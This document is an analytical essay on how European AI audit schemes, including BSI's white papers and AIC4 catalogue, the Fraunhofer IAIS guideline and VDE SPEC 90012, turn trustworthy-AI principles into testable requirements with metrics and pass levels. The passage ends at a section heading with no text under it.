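# Turning AI principles into testable audit requirements

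## The 2022 white paper and the gap between principles and tests

In an AI audit, an auditor gathers evidence on whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria, and reports the result. Finance and aviation have had such audits for decades, but AI auditing is young, and much of the difficulty lies in the criteria. Around 2019, governments, companies and research bodies published dozens of lists of AI principles. One of the most influential in Europe was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of the European Commission. It set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group added self-assessment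 questions for developers but set no pass mark. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would make several of these requirements legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in health care, justice and policing. The draft required an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but did not specify that level.

The word "appropriate" gives an auditor little to test. Four European efforts have tried to be more specific: a May 2022 white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its partners; AIC4, BSI's catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services; the assessment catalogue of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS; and the standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act.

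### What makes a requirement testable

A testable requirement specifies a property, a metric, the test data or procedure, the conditions of use and the level that counts as passing. If any of these is missing, two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

*Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) describes a trial audit in which BSI applied draft requirements to a traffic-sign classifier that was normally more than 99 percent accurate. One requirement was that performance must comply with "the allowed worst-case error". That is still a principle, because it sets no figure for that error. BSI turned it into a test by requiring accuracy above 90 percent in heavy rain. The classifier got 2,031 of 2,580 samples right, or 78.72 percent, and failed. A second version of the test kept the 90 percent threshold but replaced the rain with a deliberate attack, in which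 an algorithm computes small misleading changes to the image. Accuracy fell to 21.40 percent.

Another requirement in the same trial was that the training, test and evaluation data be independent. The auditors saw in the source code that the data was split into three disjoint sets, and they passed the system on this requirement. This is a process requirement, which concerns what the developers did and needs no performance threshold. Such requirements matter because testing a model on data it has already seen doesn't show how well it handles new data. But a system can satisfy all of them and still misread signs in the rain, as this one did.

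A test score above the required threshold may not be enough to show that a system meets it. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria and its research partners, gives the example of a classifier that must exceed 90 percent accuracy and scores 94 percent in the test. With 100 test samples, a system with a true accuracy of only 90 percent would score at least 94 percent about 12 times in 100 (a p-value of 0.117), so at the usual 5 percent significance level the auditor cannot conclude that the classifier passes. With 200 samples and the same score, the p-value drops to 0.032 and the classifier passes.

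The choice of samples matters as much as their number. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that detects scratches on metal parts, of which 80 percent are blue and 20 percent red. In a simple random sample, it can reach 80 percent accuracy by classifying every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the auditor draws equal numbers of each colour, the system needs at least 60 percent accuracy on the red parts to reach 80 percent overall. A requirement of "80 percent accuracy" without a sampling rule therefore doesn't settle whether the system may fail on a whole class of products.

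Robustness, the ability of a system to keep performing when its inputs vary, adds another complication because a test can only establish robustness to particular kinds of change. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to every other. For example, a classifier that withstands noise of a stated severity may still fail in fog.

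### What a test can add to a principle

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, makes the best-known argument that lists of principles are not enough in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He notes that AI principles resemble the classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. He argues that these work in medicine because doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. The profession also has a long history of working out what good conduct is, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can hold doctors to account. In his view, AI development has no real equivalent of any of these. He also warns that words such as "fairness" allow people with incompatible views to sign the same document, so their disagreement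 returns when somebody has to build the system.

Tests supply part of the missing method, and they give regulators and courts a standard to which they can hold a provider (whoever develops a system and puts it on the market). They do not give developers a duty of loyalty to the people their systems affect, or settle the disagreement that Mittelstadt describes. That disagreement becomes one about where to set the pass level, which measurement alone cannot determine. Whoever chooses 90 percent rather than 95 is deciding how many misread signs in the rain are tolerable.

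In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to before engineers measure whether a system stays below it. Their model is aviation, where the probability that a safety-critical function such as flight control fails must not exceed one in a billion per hour of operation. They find no comparable figure for AI in the EU's AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, or China's rules. But aviation arrived at its figures after decades of experience with fairly similar machines, and one figure is unlikely to suit both a braking system and a program that sorts job applications.

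### Why neural networks resist ordinary audits

BSI had already surveyed the field once, with the German association of TÜV inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, after a workshop in October 2020. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) concluded that no generally applicable set of criteria and tools existed for showing that an AI system is unlikely to fail. In most cases, formal definitions and metrics for a system's task and environment were missing or incomplete. The paper also left trade-offs unresolved. Stronger defences against attack often lower ordinary performance, and an auditor learns more from full access to a model, but its owner may want to keep the model secret.

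The second white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems: From Principles to Practice* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), followed a year later under the same main title as the first. It gives three reasons why neural networks are harder to audit than ordinary software.

The possible inputs are too many to test exhaustively. Even colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 256^3,072 possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits.

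A network's behaviour also depends on its training data, so faults in the data, or deliberate manipulation of it, become faults in the system. The 2021 paper describes image classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag and pneumonia by the word "portable" on the X-ray. If the test images carry the same marks, testing will not reveal the error.

The inner structure of a neural network, with its millions of parameters, is hard for people to interpret. An auditor cannot read it like source code, so malfunctions and attacks are hard to find and repair.

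Mathematical proof solves only part of this problem. Researchers most often prove pointwise robustness, which means that for one input *x* and a chosen distance ε, the network assigns the same class to every input *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε. Such a proof covers all the small changes around *x*, of which there may be infinitely many, but not the next image the camera takes. Showing that the whole system is robust would require a proof for all future inputs, which Berghoff and colleagues in 2021 considered infeasible in most practical applications. At that time, methods with full guarantees worked only for small to medium networks.

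### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The 2022 paper grew out of a one-day workshop in Berlin on 26 October 2021, with three talks on research, four on industrial practice and three on standardisation. Its 21 authors came from BSI, Fraunhofer HHI, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, universities and companies such as Microsoft and Siemens. Seven worked for TÜV organisations, whose business is inspection. A finding that AI was ready for certification would have suited them, so the paper's opposite finding is more credible.

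Its main proposal is the Certification Readiness Matrix, a table that scores how well each aspect of an AI system can be audited at each stage of its life. It does not score how good any system is. The rows follow the life cycle from planning, data and training to evaluation and operation, and take in how the system sits within an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The columns are seven technical aspects:

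| Aspect | Meaning in the matrix | Finding in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including AI-specific ones | Much work left |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and assets from harm | Much work left |
| Performance | Results on the relevant metrics | Partly auditable |
| Robustness | Resistance to natural variation in inputs, including variation absent from training | Much work left |
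| Interpretability and explainability | Ability of humans to understand how the system decides | Much work left |
| Traceability | Records of design decisions, data, models and operation | Among the most auditable |
| Risk management | Finding, ranking and reducing risks | Among the most auditable |

Each cell pairs a life-cycle stage with an aspect and can receive a score from 0, for no auditability, to 10, for full auditability. The applications in each of the ten talks were scored separately, and the published score for a cell is the highest score from any talk.

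Traceability and risk management did best, and performance did well in some respects, because auditors can largely adapt what they already do for other software. They know how to check that a company keeps logs and has a procedure for risks. These are mostly process requirements. The most work remains on the aspects where somebody has to say how the network itself will behave.

Berghoff and colleagues warn readers not to overrate the scores in the matrix. They had not worked out what a cell must satisfy to earn a 4 or a 7, so they scored by intuition, drawing on experience and technical knowledge. They describe the matrix as a heuristic and the scores as an illustration of it. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but the matrix still has the problem it was meant to help solve, because it gives a level without a procedure by which a second assessor could reach the same one.

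Using the maximum score for each cell creates a separate problem. The authors reasonably chose it to show what is already possible in principle, but a cell with a 9 may rest on one favourable case while the other nine talks would have earned a 2. One talk, for instance, presented a lane-keeping system whose control network has only 19 neurons, not counting the larger networks that process the camera image, so researchers could identify the role of each of the 19 in a driving decision. A high interpretability score based on such a system would be little evidence that a network with millions of parameters can be interpreted. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because the authors withheld the scores of individual talks to avoid misunderstandings. They also designed the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers had never seen it, and no talk covered all of its aspects. Neighbouring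 cells can therefore describe different systems, and perhaps no existing system could be audited as well as the whole table suggests. Adding another talk also cannot lower a maximum, so a later edition with more cases would tend to show progress even if there had been none.

The white paper limits the matrix's columns to aspects that are technical and that an assessor can judge objectively. It leaves out bias, data privacy, human oversight and ethical questions generally, which it describes as very important but in need of treatment elsewhere. The division also matches BSI's remit, since von Twickel lists ethics among the matters that are not relevant to the office. Of the expert group's seven requirements, the matrix covers technical robustness and safety, much of transparency and some of accountability, which is a narrow selection for a paper subtitled "From Principles to Practice".

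The line between objective and ethical aspects is also less firm than it looks. An assessor can measure whether a skin-cancer detector performs worse on dark skin with the same tools that measure its overall accuracy, an example Berghoff and colleagues had themselves used in 2021. Measurement cannot determine how large a gap to accept, but robustness has a column even though measurement cannot determine how much of it to require either.

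The paper defines robustness and judges the methods for it immature. It treats deliberate attacks as a security matter and sets no metric or pass level for robustness. The talk on camera-based driving systems came closest to a method. The speaker proposed generating test data with controlled amounts of uncertainty and measuring how the network's performance changes. The speaker also asked how much uncertainty is tolerable but gave no figure, because the field had no agreed procedure for assessing robustness.

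### A face scanner and a skin-lesion app

Two other talks show what goes wrong when a test measures too little or an audit's result is hard to read.

The first concerned biometric systems, which recognise people by face, fingerprint or retina. Unlike most of AI, this field has established schemes with a metric and a pass level. The metric is the false acceptance rate, the share of attempts by the wrong person that the system lets through. A system with a very low measured rate and protection against ordinary spoofing can still be open to attacks on its neural network. The rate is a sound measure of how often the system accepts the impostors in the test, but an attacker searches for the one input that works, such as a pair of glasses with a specially printed frame. The speaker wanted existing schemes to add tests of resistance to such inputs, checks that the system relies on relevant features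 rather than, say, the background, and checks on how easily an outsider can copy the model.

The other talk presented an audit of an app that looks for skin cancer and connects to a dermatological telemedicine service. The auditors used the catalogue that TÜV Austria had developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes about 200 requirements on secure software development, how the model functions, and ethics and data protection. Auditors review documents, interview the responsible staff, inspect test reports and measurements, and list any failures in a written report. A certificate lasts three years, with a further check every year or after major changes.

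The catalogue mixes the two kinds of requirement. It requires a test set that the developers did not touch during development, and performance on that set must meet defined minimums. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that, in the current version, these minimums vary by system and follow from the business case, legal obligations and a risk analysis, while the strictness of the statistical test depends on how much risk the developers are willing to bear. The provider therefore largely proposes its own pass level, and the auditor, an outside expert, checks whether it makes sense and can object. This arrangement is workable, and it may be the only workable one for a catalogue that must fit every industry. However, outsiders can hardly judge how strict it is in practice, because the full text, which includes further demands for proof and notes for the auditor, is private. Applicants receive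 a description of the requirements.

According to the summary of the talk, the audit of the app raised critical issues with personal data and with bias in the data, and showed that the developers had consistently applied "ethics by design". The summary contains no error rate, threshold or comparison between groups of patients, so a reader has to take the conclusion on trust. It is also unclear how the app fits the catalogue, which in 2021 covered only low-risk uses. Winter and colleagues reserve their two lower levels of criticality for systems that can do at most limited, non-permanent harm to living beings, but a missed melanoma can kill. The dermatologists behind the app may have lowered the risk, but the summary does not give the level the auditors chose.

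The talk based its ethics on the medical principles that Mittelstadt thought people could not simply apply to AI. Its most concrete findings, on privacy and bias, do not fit any of the matrix's seven columns.

### What became of the matrix and its forecast

The white paper set out a plan to develop scoring requirements for every cell within a year and then update the matrix regularly. Neither appears to have happened. In June 2023, von Twickel still presented the matrix of May 2022 and mentioned no scoring scheme, and none seems to have been published since. A successor may exist under another name, since Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, lists a "certification framework" from Fraunhofer HHI among the German sources on AI testing.

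BSI itself moved towards requirements for particular uses of AI. The traffic-sign trial was part of a vehicle project that drew up 50 general requirements and then tried some of them on a real classifier. BSI has since published a catalogue of almost 100 criteria for finance, according to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a page by the consultancy d-fine. This approach is probably better, because a pass level needs conditions of use, and a table meant for all AI systems does not include any.

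The paper also predicted that breakthroughs allowing full auditability of security, safety, robustness and interpretability were unlikely in the near future. For robustness this has held, although there has been progress. The statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time. It uses the distribution of these scores to estimate the probability that a random change will cause an error. A second step repeats this for a sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and computes a margin of error. The auditor does not need access to the model's internals. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, the estimates came within one percentage point of the true probability and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

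That is a measurement with a stated error, which the field mostly lacked in 2022, but its scope is narrow. The method assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not always hold, and mention language models faced with random typing errors. The method does not cover deliberate attacks. The comparison with exact results comes from tiny networks, because exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

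Owotogbe and colleagues looked for an agreed list of what a robustness audit should include and found none. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and put them to 128 practitioners, who broadly agreed with them. The final list has 44 requirements, but nobody has yet tried it in a real audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) still describes specifying measurable constraints as one of the field's open challenges.

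The evidence on interpretability is thinner, but it also fits the forecast. Schweighofer and colleagues use explanation methods to look for possible failures, such as a model that has picked up on the wrong feature, but they do not treat an explanation as proof that a model is sound. One typical mistake they list from their audits is that developers became overconfident because a heat map showed the model attending to the centre of an object. A heat map of this kind, with the most influential regions in red, had been enough for a pass in BSI's traffic-sign trial.

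## BSI's AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services

BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) fifteen months before the white paper. It gives auditors criteria for machine-learning services that run in the cloud, such as programs that classify images or process speech. BSI's guidance on the catalogue, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, explains that BSI started with cloud services because a company that rents one has to assess its own risks but usually cannot see what the provider has done to protect the service. An audit report is meant to supply that information. Use of the catalogue is voluntary.

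AIC4 extends C5, BSI's catalogue of minimum security requirements for all cloud services, first published in 2016. The 2020 edition of C5 covers 17 areas, including staff, physical security and encryption, and AIC4 adds only the requirements that machine learning makes necessary. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires the provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 extends this to attacks specific to AI. BSI therefore advises customers to ask for a report on each catalogue. In principle, BSI would allow AIC4 to be combined with a comparable catalogue instead of C5, but the audit firm KPMG treats a valid C5 attestation as a precondition.

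The criteria fall into seven areas. *Explainable AI*, a 2021 guide by Cognigy, a chatbot company that went through an AIC4 audit, describes most of them in some detail.

| Area | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Analyse threats, test the service regularly and protect it against manipulation |
| Performance and functionality | Define and measure performance for the intended use, with metrics such as accuracy, sensitivity or error rate |
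| Reliability | Keep logs and backups, provide enough resources, and investigate errors and failures |
| Data quality | Use training data of suitable quality and quantity |
| Data management | Take data from trusted sources, document it and control who has access |
| Explainability | Analyse whether users need explanations, act on the result and document the limits |
| Bias | Look for bias with mathematical methods and reduce any that turns up |

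AIC4's area on bias covers bias only where it affects information security, because ethics lies outside BSI's remit. Cognigy nevertheless lists equal treatment of users, whatever their origin or dialect, among the benefits of meeting the criteria. A customer worried about discrimination should not rely on an AIC4 report to rule it out.

The explainability criteria, EX-01 and EX-02, require measures only if the provider's own analysis finds a need for them. BSI acknowledges that the provider's decisions largely shape the content of these criteria, so it wants the audit report to include the analysis, the measures and their limitations.

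### What the auditor attests

AIC4 takes its audit procedure from C5, BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing* (2020). In the foreword, BSI's president explains that the office defined security goals but let providers decide how to reach them. Accounting firms carry out the audits, because a national authority could hardly inspect global cloud services on its own. They work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts.

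An audit usually results in an attestation. The provider's management describes its controls, the measures that make harmful events less likely or detect them. It then states in writing that these controls are suitable for meeting the criteria and, if the audit extends that far, that they work. The auditor checks this statement for material errors. Under C5, a statement has such an error if it conceals that controls are unsuitable, missing or ineffective, if it misstates or omits facts that customers need to judge the service's security, or if it misleads them through sweeping generalisations or a slanted account. Since 2020, C5 has also allowed a direct audit, in which the auditor examines the service itself against the criteria and reports the facts.

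An attestation can cover the design of the controls at one date or their operation over a period. HKKG's *Prüfungsurteil eines unabhängigen Wirtschaftsprüfers* (2026), a C5 opinion on the Warsaw cloud company CloudFerro, covers their design as of 27 February 2026. According to Cognigy, AIC4 auditors first examine design and implementation, then return a few months later to check whether the processes work. A report on operation is much better evidence, because an audit of the design would not reveal if a provider stopped running a sound monthly test in the second month.

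In 2020 BSI changed the German title of C5 from a catalogue of "requirements" to one of "criteria". Providers had rarely copied the requirements into their own rules, and auditors had instead checked whether the providers' existing controls reached the same level. AIC4 follows this approach, so the auditor mainly examines controls that the provider has designed for itself.

### Robustness, from threats to remaining risk

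AIC4 puts deliberate attacks and robustness in the same area, whereas the white paper's matrix separates them. Under SR-02, the provider must first analyse attacks specific to AI, including those that extract data from a model. Cognigy, for example, listed threats such as manipulated training data and rated each by likelihood and impact. An auditor can inspect the list, the ratings and the procedure behind them. This stage has no performance metric, and the provider decides which threats are serious.

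The provider must then develop suitable tests for malicious attacks and run them regularly. The auditor's evidence is the test procedure and the records of past runs. AIC4 proposes performance metrics, such as accuracy and error rate, that a provider could also measure while the model is under attack. But BSI sets no minimum score for robustness, so a provider can choose a weak attack or a low target and still have a test to show the auditor.

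If the analysis or the tests reveal a weakness, the provider must put safeguards in place, such as training the model on manipulated images so that it classifies them correctly. The auditor checks that the safeguard exists and, in an audit over a period, that it operates as described. A control counts as "effective" here if it does enough to meet the criterion. Since the criterion sets no minimum accuracy under attack, a model can have effective controls and still be fairly easy to fool.

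Some risk will remain, and AIC4 deals with it through disclosure. The provider must explain in the audit report what form of robustness the service has, its extent and its limits. The auditor checks that this account is not materially wrong. The customer then decides whether the service is robust enough for its purpose, and BSI states that the customer bears any remaining risk. BSI also says it is an open question how far robustness can be audited at all.

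These are mostly process requirements, and they become testable only when the provider adds the missing parts.

### Targets of the provider's own choosing

The main objection to AIC4 is that a service can satisfy it with modest targets. For example, a traffic-sign classifier failed BSI's later trial with 21.40 percent accuracy under attack. A company that offered the same classifier as a cloud service and set itself a target of 20 percent could report that result as a success. An auditor might well object that 20 percent is unsuitable for road signs, but AIC4 contains no figure to support the objection.

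BSI replies that the report makes the provider's choices visible. A carmaker that reads "20 percent" can choose another provider, while a company that sorts holiday photos may not care about attacks at all. Any single threshold would be too strict for one of them or too lax for the other. Under the rule on material errors, a provider that leaves out the 20 percent and merely calls its service "robust" also risks an objection from the auditor. BSI warns, however, that the existence of a report does not show that a service's robustness is appropriate for the customer's application.

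The reply has merit, but it depends on customers who can read such a report critically. BSI recommends that they request the AIC4 and C5 reports at the outset and then regularly, for example every year, and analyse them in depth. BSI does not select the auditors, receive the reports or review them. A bank with a security department can do this work, but a small firm probably won't. The people who talk to the firm's chatbot are not the provider's customers and have no part in the arrangement. Customers also can't easily compare two services if one provider reports accuracy under a weak attack and the other reports a different measure under a strong one.

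Owotogbe and colleagues partly support BSI's approach. They argue that certification schemes should set common rules for backing up a claim of robustness instead of imposing one test, metric or threshold. An audit should start from a clearly defined claim, not from whichever test is available. But they also want schemes to fix the minimum evidence, auditor competence and how findings are closed. A rule that every report must state the attack, its strength, the number of samples and the resulting score would partly meet these demands. It would let providers set their own targets while still allowing customers to compare services.

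### The services with an attestation

Nobody has to report an AIC4 audit to BSI, so it is hard to know how many services have had one. Cognigy announced in 2021 that the accounting firm PwC had successfully audited its platform, Cognigy.AI, on which companies build chatbots and telephone bots. Cognigy also names a Deutsche Telekom service built on the platform, but it lists Telekom among the companies still going through the process, so it is unclear whether PwC had finished that audit. Cognigy's guide is marketing material and gives no robustness scores.

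According to the guide, a provider usually assesses its readiness with the audit firm before the audit. This lets them find problems early, so that they do not appear in the final report as "exceptions", the term for risks that the auditor flags. The practice may well lead to better controls, but it also means that the firm judging the controls has already gone through them with the provider. BSI says that the value of a report depends on the auditor's independence.

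Platforms raise a further difficulty because customers strongly influence how the finished product behaves. Cognigy's customers, for example, design the dialogues and can train their own language models on the platform. An audit of the platform can establish that the provider tests its own components and offers suitable tools, but not how well a particular insurer's bot copes with a caller who phrases things oddly, which the insurer needs to know.

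### AIC4 in 2026

AIC4 remains available, but BSI has decided not to update it, saying that international work on test criteria and methods is still under way and changing fast. The catalogue was written mainly for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks used to classify images or process language. BSI had intended to cover two other methods later: federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Without an update, both gaps remain, and the gap on reinforcement learning is now serious because developers rely heavily on it to train large language models.

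Audit firms still sell AIC4 services. KPMG presents AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to prepare for the AI Act, although the catalogue appeared two months before the Commission proposed that law. The firm also offers help with "AIC4 certification", but according to BSI no certification procedure exists. Providers receive an auditor's report instead. In 2025, Meyer-Vitali still counted the catalogue among the important German sources on AI testing. It can still serve as a checklist for a conventional machine-learning service, but it is a poor guide to what an audit of a current language model should include.

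### From one cloud catalogue to a family

BSI's later catalogues cover more specific uses. The finance catalogue of June 2025 is for banks and insurers across the EU. According to a summary by the consultancy Iason, it starts with a questionnaire about the system, and the answers determine how the rest of the assessment proceeds. An institution can assess itself or hire an external auditor.

The finance catalogue treats robustness more precisely than AIC4, which leaves the provider to develop suitable tests. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the security consultancy usd, explains that the finance catalogue links questions about procedures with technical tests for robustness and other subjects. BSI says the catalogue also suggests test methods and tools. An assessor in a bank therefore starts with a known kind of use and a choice of methods, neither of which AIC4 can supply for cloud services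 in general. But BSI only suggests these methods, and it does not promise pass levels. The check may also be weaker, since a bank that assesses itself has no outside auditor to contradict it.

The catalogue for public administration is a non-binding guide to generative AI. It covers a system from development to decommissioning and, as usd reports, includes guidelines on risk analysis, documentation and regular review, which are again process requirements. BSI has gone furthest towards measurement in a draft catalogue on training data, which contains 143 metrics and methods according to heise online's *Data quality*. They help an assessor check, for instance, whether a dataset covers rare cases and represents subgroups adequately. Metrics for data are easier to standardise than metrics for a model's behaviour, but good data doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand an attack.

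In the summer of 2026 BSI returned to a general framework. usd's *A5* (2026) reports on the community draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), on which BSI invited comments until 31 August. The framework applies to anyone who develops, provides or operates an AI system, in the cloud or elsewhere. Its first part is a baseline module independent of technology and application, and the audit method again follows C5 and ISAE 3000.

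A baseline meant for every use can hardly include a robustness threshold, so providers will probably still choose their own targets unless BSI adds modules that set levels for particular uses. Who reads the reports would then matter even more than it does under AIC4, because A5 is also meant to help organisations meet their legal duties.

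## Fraunhofer IAIS's assessment catalogue

AIC4 lets a provider choose its own targets. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) also requires the developer to justify them. The developer derives each target from the risks of the particular application, and an assessor judges whether the reasons are sound. Most of the authors work at Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute near Bonn. They published the catalogue in German in July 2021, five months after AIC4, and in English in January 2023. They criticise AIC4 because it doesn't specify its requirements on AI risks or explain how to check whether a particular system meets them.

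The catalogue covers applications based on machine learning. An assessor examines the whole application in its context of use: the model, the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, and the surrounding software. The catalogue groups its requirements into six dimensions adapted from the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

| Dimension | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Fairness | No unjustified disadvantage for individuals or groups |
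| Autonomy and control | A suitable division of tasks between people and the system, and well-informed users |
| Transparency | Results that users and experts can understand and trace |
| Reliability | Correct outputs, robustness, detection of unsuitable inputs, realistic estimates of uncertainty |
| Safety and security | Protection against accidents and manipulation, mainly through the components around the model |
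| Data protection | Protection of personal data (privacy) and of trade secrets |

### From a description to a verdict

An external assessment begins with a short profile of the application. The profile describes the task, the inputs and outputs, the intended context, the contexts in which the system should not be used, and whether the model continues to learn in operation.

The next step is to rate the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. A dimension rated low needs no further assessment. Fairness, for example, would be rated low for a program that predicts machine failures. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did no damage, a program that gave random answers would do just as well.

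Each remaining dimension splits into risk areas. Reliability has five: ordinary inputs, robustness, inputs the model cannot be expected to handle, estimates of uncertainty, and changes during operation. For each area, the developer analyses what could go wrong and sets objectives that describe an acceptable remaining risk. Criteria make the objectives checkable. Where possible, a criterion consists of a metric and a "target interval", the range of values that counts as passing. The catalogue lists common metrics, but the developer chooses among them, sets the interval and justifies both in writing. If no metric fits, the developer can use a qualitative criterion instead.

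The developer then documents the measures meant to meet the criteria. These measures concern the data, the AI component (the model with its processing steps), the surrounding system, or operation. For each measure, the catalogue specifies whether the evidence should be a document, a test report, a description of a process or some combination. In one example, an image classifier turned out to recognise ships by the waves around them, so the developers retrained it on pictures with more varied waves. The documentation should include both the weakness and the remedy.

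An application that misses a criterion does not automatically fail. The assessor records the gap and judges whether the remaining risk in the dimension is negligible, acceptable though not negligible, or unacceptable. The verdict then follows strict rules, though nearly everything that feeds into them is open to argument. The application cannot be judged trustworthy if any remaining risk is unacceptable, and it passes if all are negligible. In the cases between, the developer must show that the remaining risks can hardly be avoided because reducing them would conflict with another dimension, not just because it would cost too much, and must defend the chosen priority.

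### A skin-lesion classifier, with invented figures

Suppose a company develops a classifier that looks for skin cancer in photographs, like the app in the TÜV Austria audit. All figures in this example are invented. An error could seriously harm a patient, so the need for protection in reliability is high. For ordinary inputs, the company requires the classifier to detect at least 90 percent of malignant cases, with the lower end of a 95 percent Wilson interval also at or above 90 percent.

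A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true detection rate. If the classifier detects a share *p* of *n* malignant cases, the lower end is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If the classifier detects 465 of 500 cases, the lower end is about 90.4 percent and it passes. If it detects 93 of 100, the measured rate is still 93 percent, but the lower end is about 86.3 percent and it fails.

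The catalogue does not prescribe the 90 percent or the interval, so the company has to justify both, perhaps by comparison with dermatologists' detection rate. It also needs a criterion for false alarms, since a program that labelled every mole malignant would detect all cancers. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend using as many performance metrics as possible, so that developers do not optimise for one and neglect the rest.

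Fairness can conflict with data protection. Suppose that only 50 of the 500 malignant cases are on dark skin and that the classifier detects 46 of them. The detection rate is 92 percent, but the lower end of the confidence interval is only about 81 percent. The company could get better evidence by collecting more photographs of dark skin, but these are sensitive health data, so collecting them would increase the data protection risk. If the company argued that the gap was therefore unavoidable, an assessor would have good reason to reject the argument, because the company could ask patients for their consent.

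### New lamps and new cameras

Poretschkin and colleagues treat natural disturbances and deliberately misleading inputs together, as AIC4 does. For changes in lighting or cameras, the company would list the disturbances it expects, then estimate how often and how strongly each occurs and what harm an error could do. It would also define an "application boundary", the level of disturbance up to which the classifier should still work, such as a minimum brightness and sharpness for the photographs.

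Each disturbance within the boundary needs a metric and a target interval. The company tests the classifier on suitable images, then the finished app under realistic conditions. The test images must differ enough from the training images, because a model trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may still fail at 45. Photographs beyond the boundary belong to a separate risk area, which requires the app to detect them and respond safely, for instance by asking for a new picture.

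Suppose the classifier detects 445 of 500 malignant cases in dim light, which puts the lower end of the confidence interval at about 86.0 percent. The catalogue allows different targets for different levels of disturbance, so the classifier passes if the company has justified a target of 85 percent for dim light and fails if the target is still 90. The company could also place dim light outside the boundary, and then would only have to show that the app rejects such photographs. Where the company sets the boundary can matter as much as the target, and is easier to overlook.

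The developer normally proposes the disturbances, the boundary and the targets, and the assessor can challenge all of them. The assessor can also run separate tests instead of relying on the developer's results, which gives the verdict more weight. The assessor still has no official figure to use in overruling a low target, but the developer has to give reasons for the target, and weak reasons are easier to challenge than a number given without any.

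### Grades as an alternative

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) takes a different approach. The document, VDE SPEC 90012, comes from the German electrical engineering association VDE, and a group that included Bosch, Siemens, SAP and several universities worked on it. It divides each of five values, such as privacy or reliability, into criteria. Each criterion has several questions about the system, called indicators, and each indicator has "observables", which describe what an assessor would find at grades from A (best) to G.

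One indicator covers robustness to changes in the environment, such as rain, dust, lens effects and noise. A system gets an A if it monitors changes in its surroundings and can adapt to them, a C if it is robust only in part of its intended domain, and a G if it is not robust. The grade descriptions contain no error rate, so a skin-lesion app's detection rate in dim light would not by itself determine its grade.

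The assessor combines grades by converting them into scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, then averaging and rounding. An A and a B, for example, average 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B. Some indicators are necessary conditions, and a G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G. But no such rule applies when the assessor combines criteria into a value such as reliability, which has one criterion for design and one for operation. A system with a G for design and an A for operation would score 3, a D overall.

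Products with the same indicators are graded on the same scale, much like the energy labels on refrigerators, so a buyer can compare them and demand at least a B for privacy. The specification sets no minimum grade. Its main weakness is that it grades systems independently of the risk they pose, so a hospital cannot tell from a D whether the fault matters for its patients. A reasoned case in the IAIS style can explain this, but the hospital would struggle to compare two such cases if the developers had chosen different metrics and boundaries.

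A later German project, MISSION KI, combines the two approaches. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, its quality standard draws on VDE SPEC 90012, the IAIS catalogue and AIC4. The standard takes its four-level structure from VDE and uses an analysis of protection needs to decide which values apply. It is voluntary and covers low-risk applications, according to a VDE press release (2025). The project's partners include Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab. VDE also sells assessments under the standard, and its consultants support customers throughout and document the results with them. This probably helps companies find faults, but it is a weak form of independent checking.

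### What happened in pilot audits

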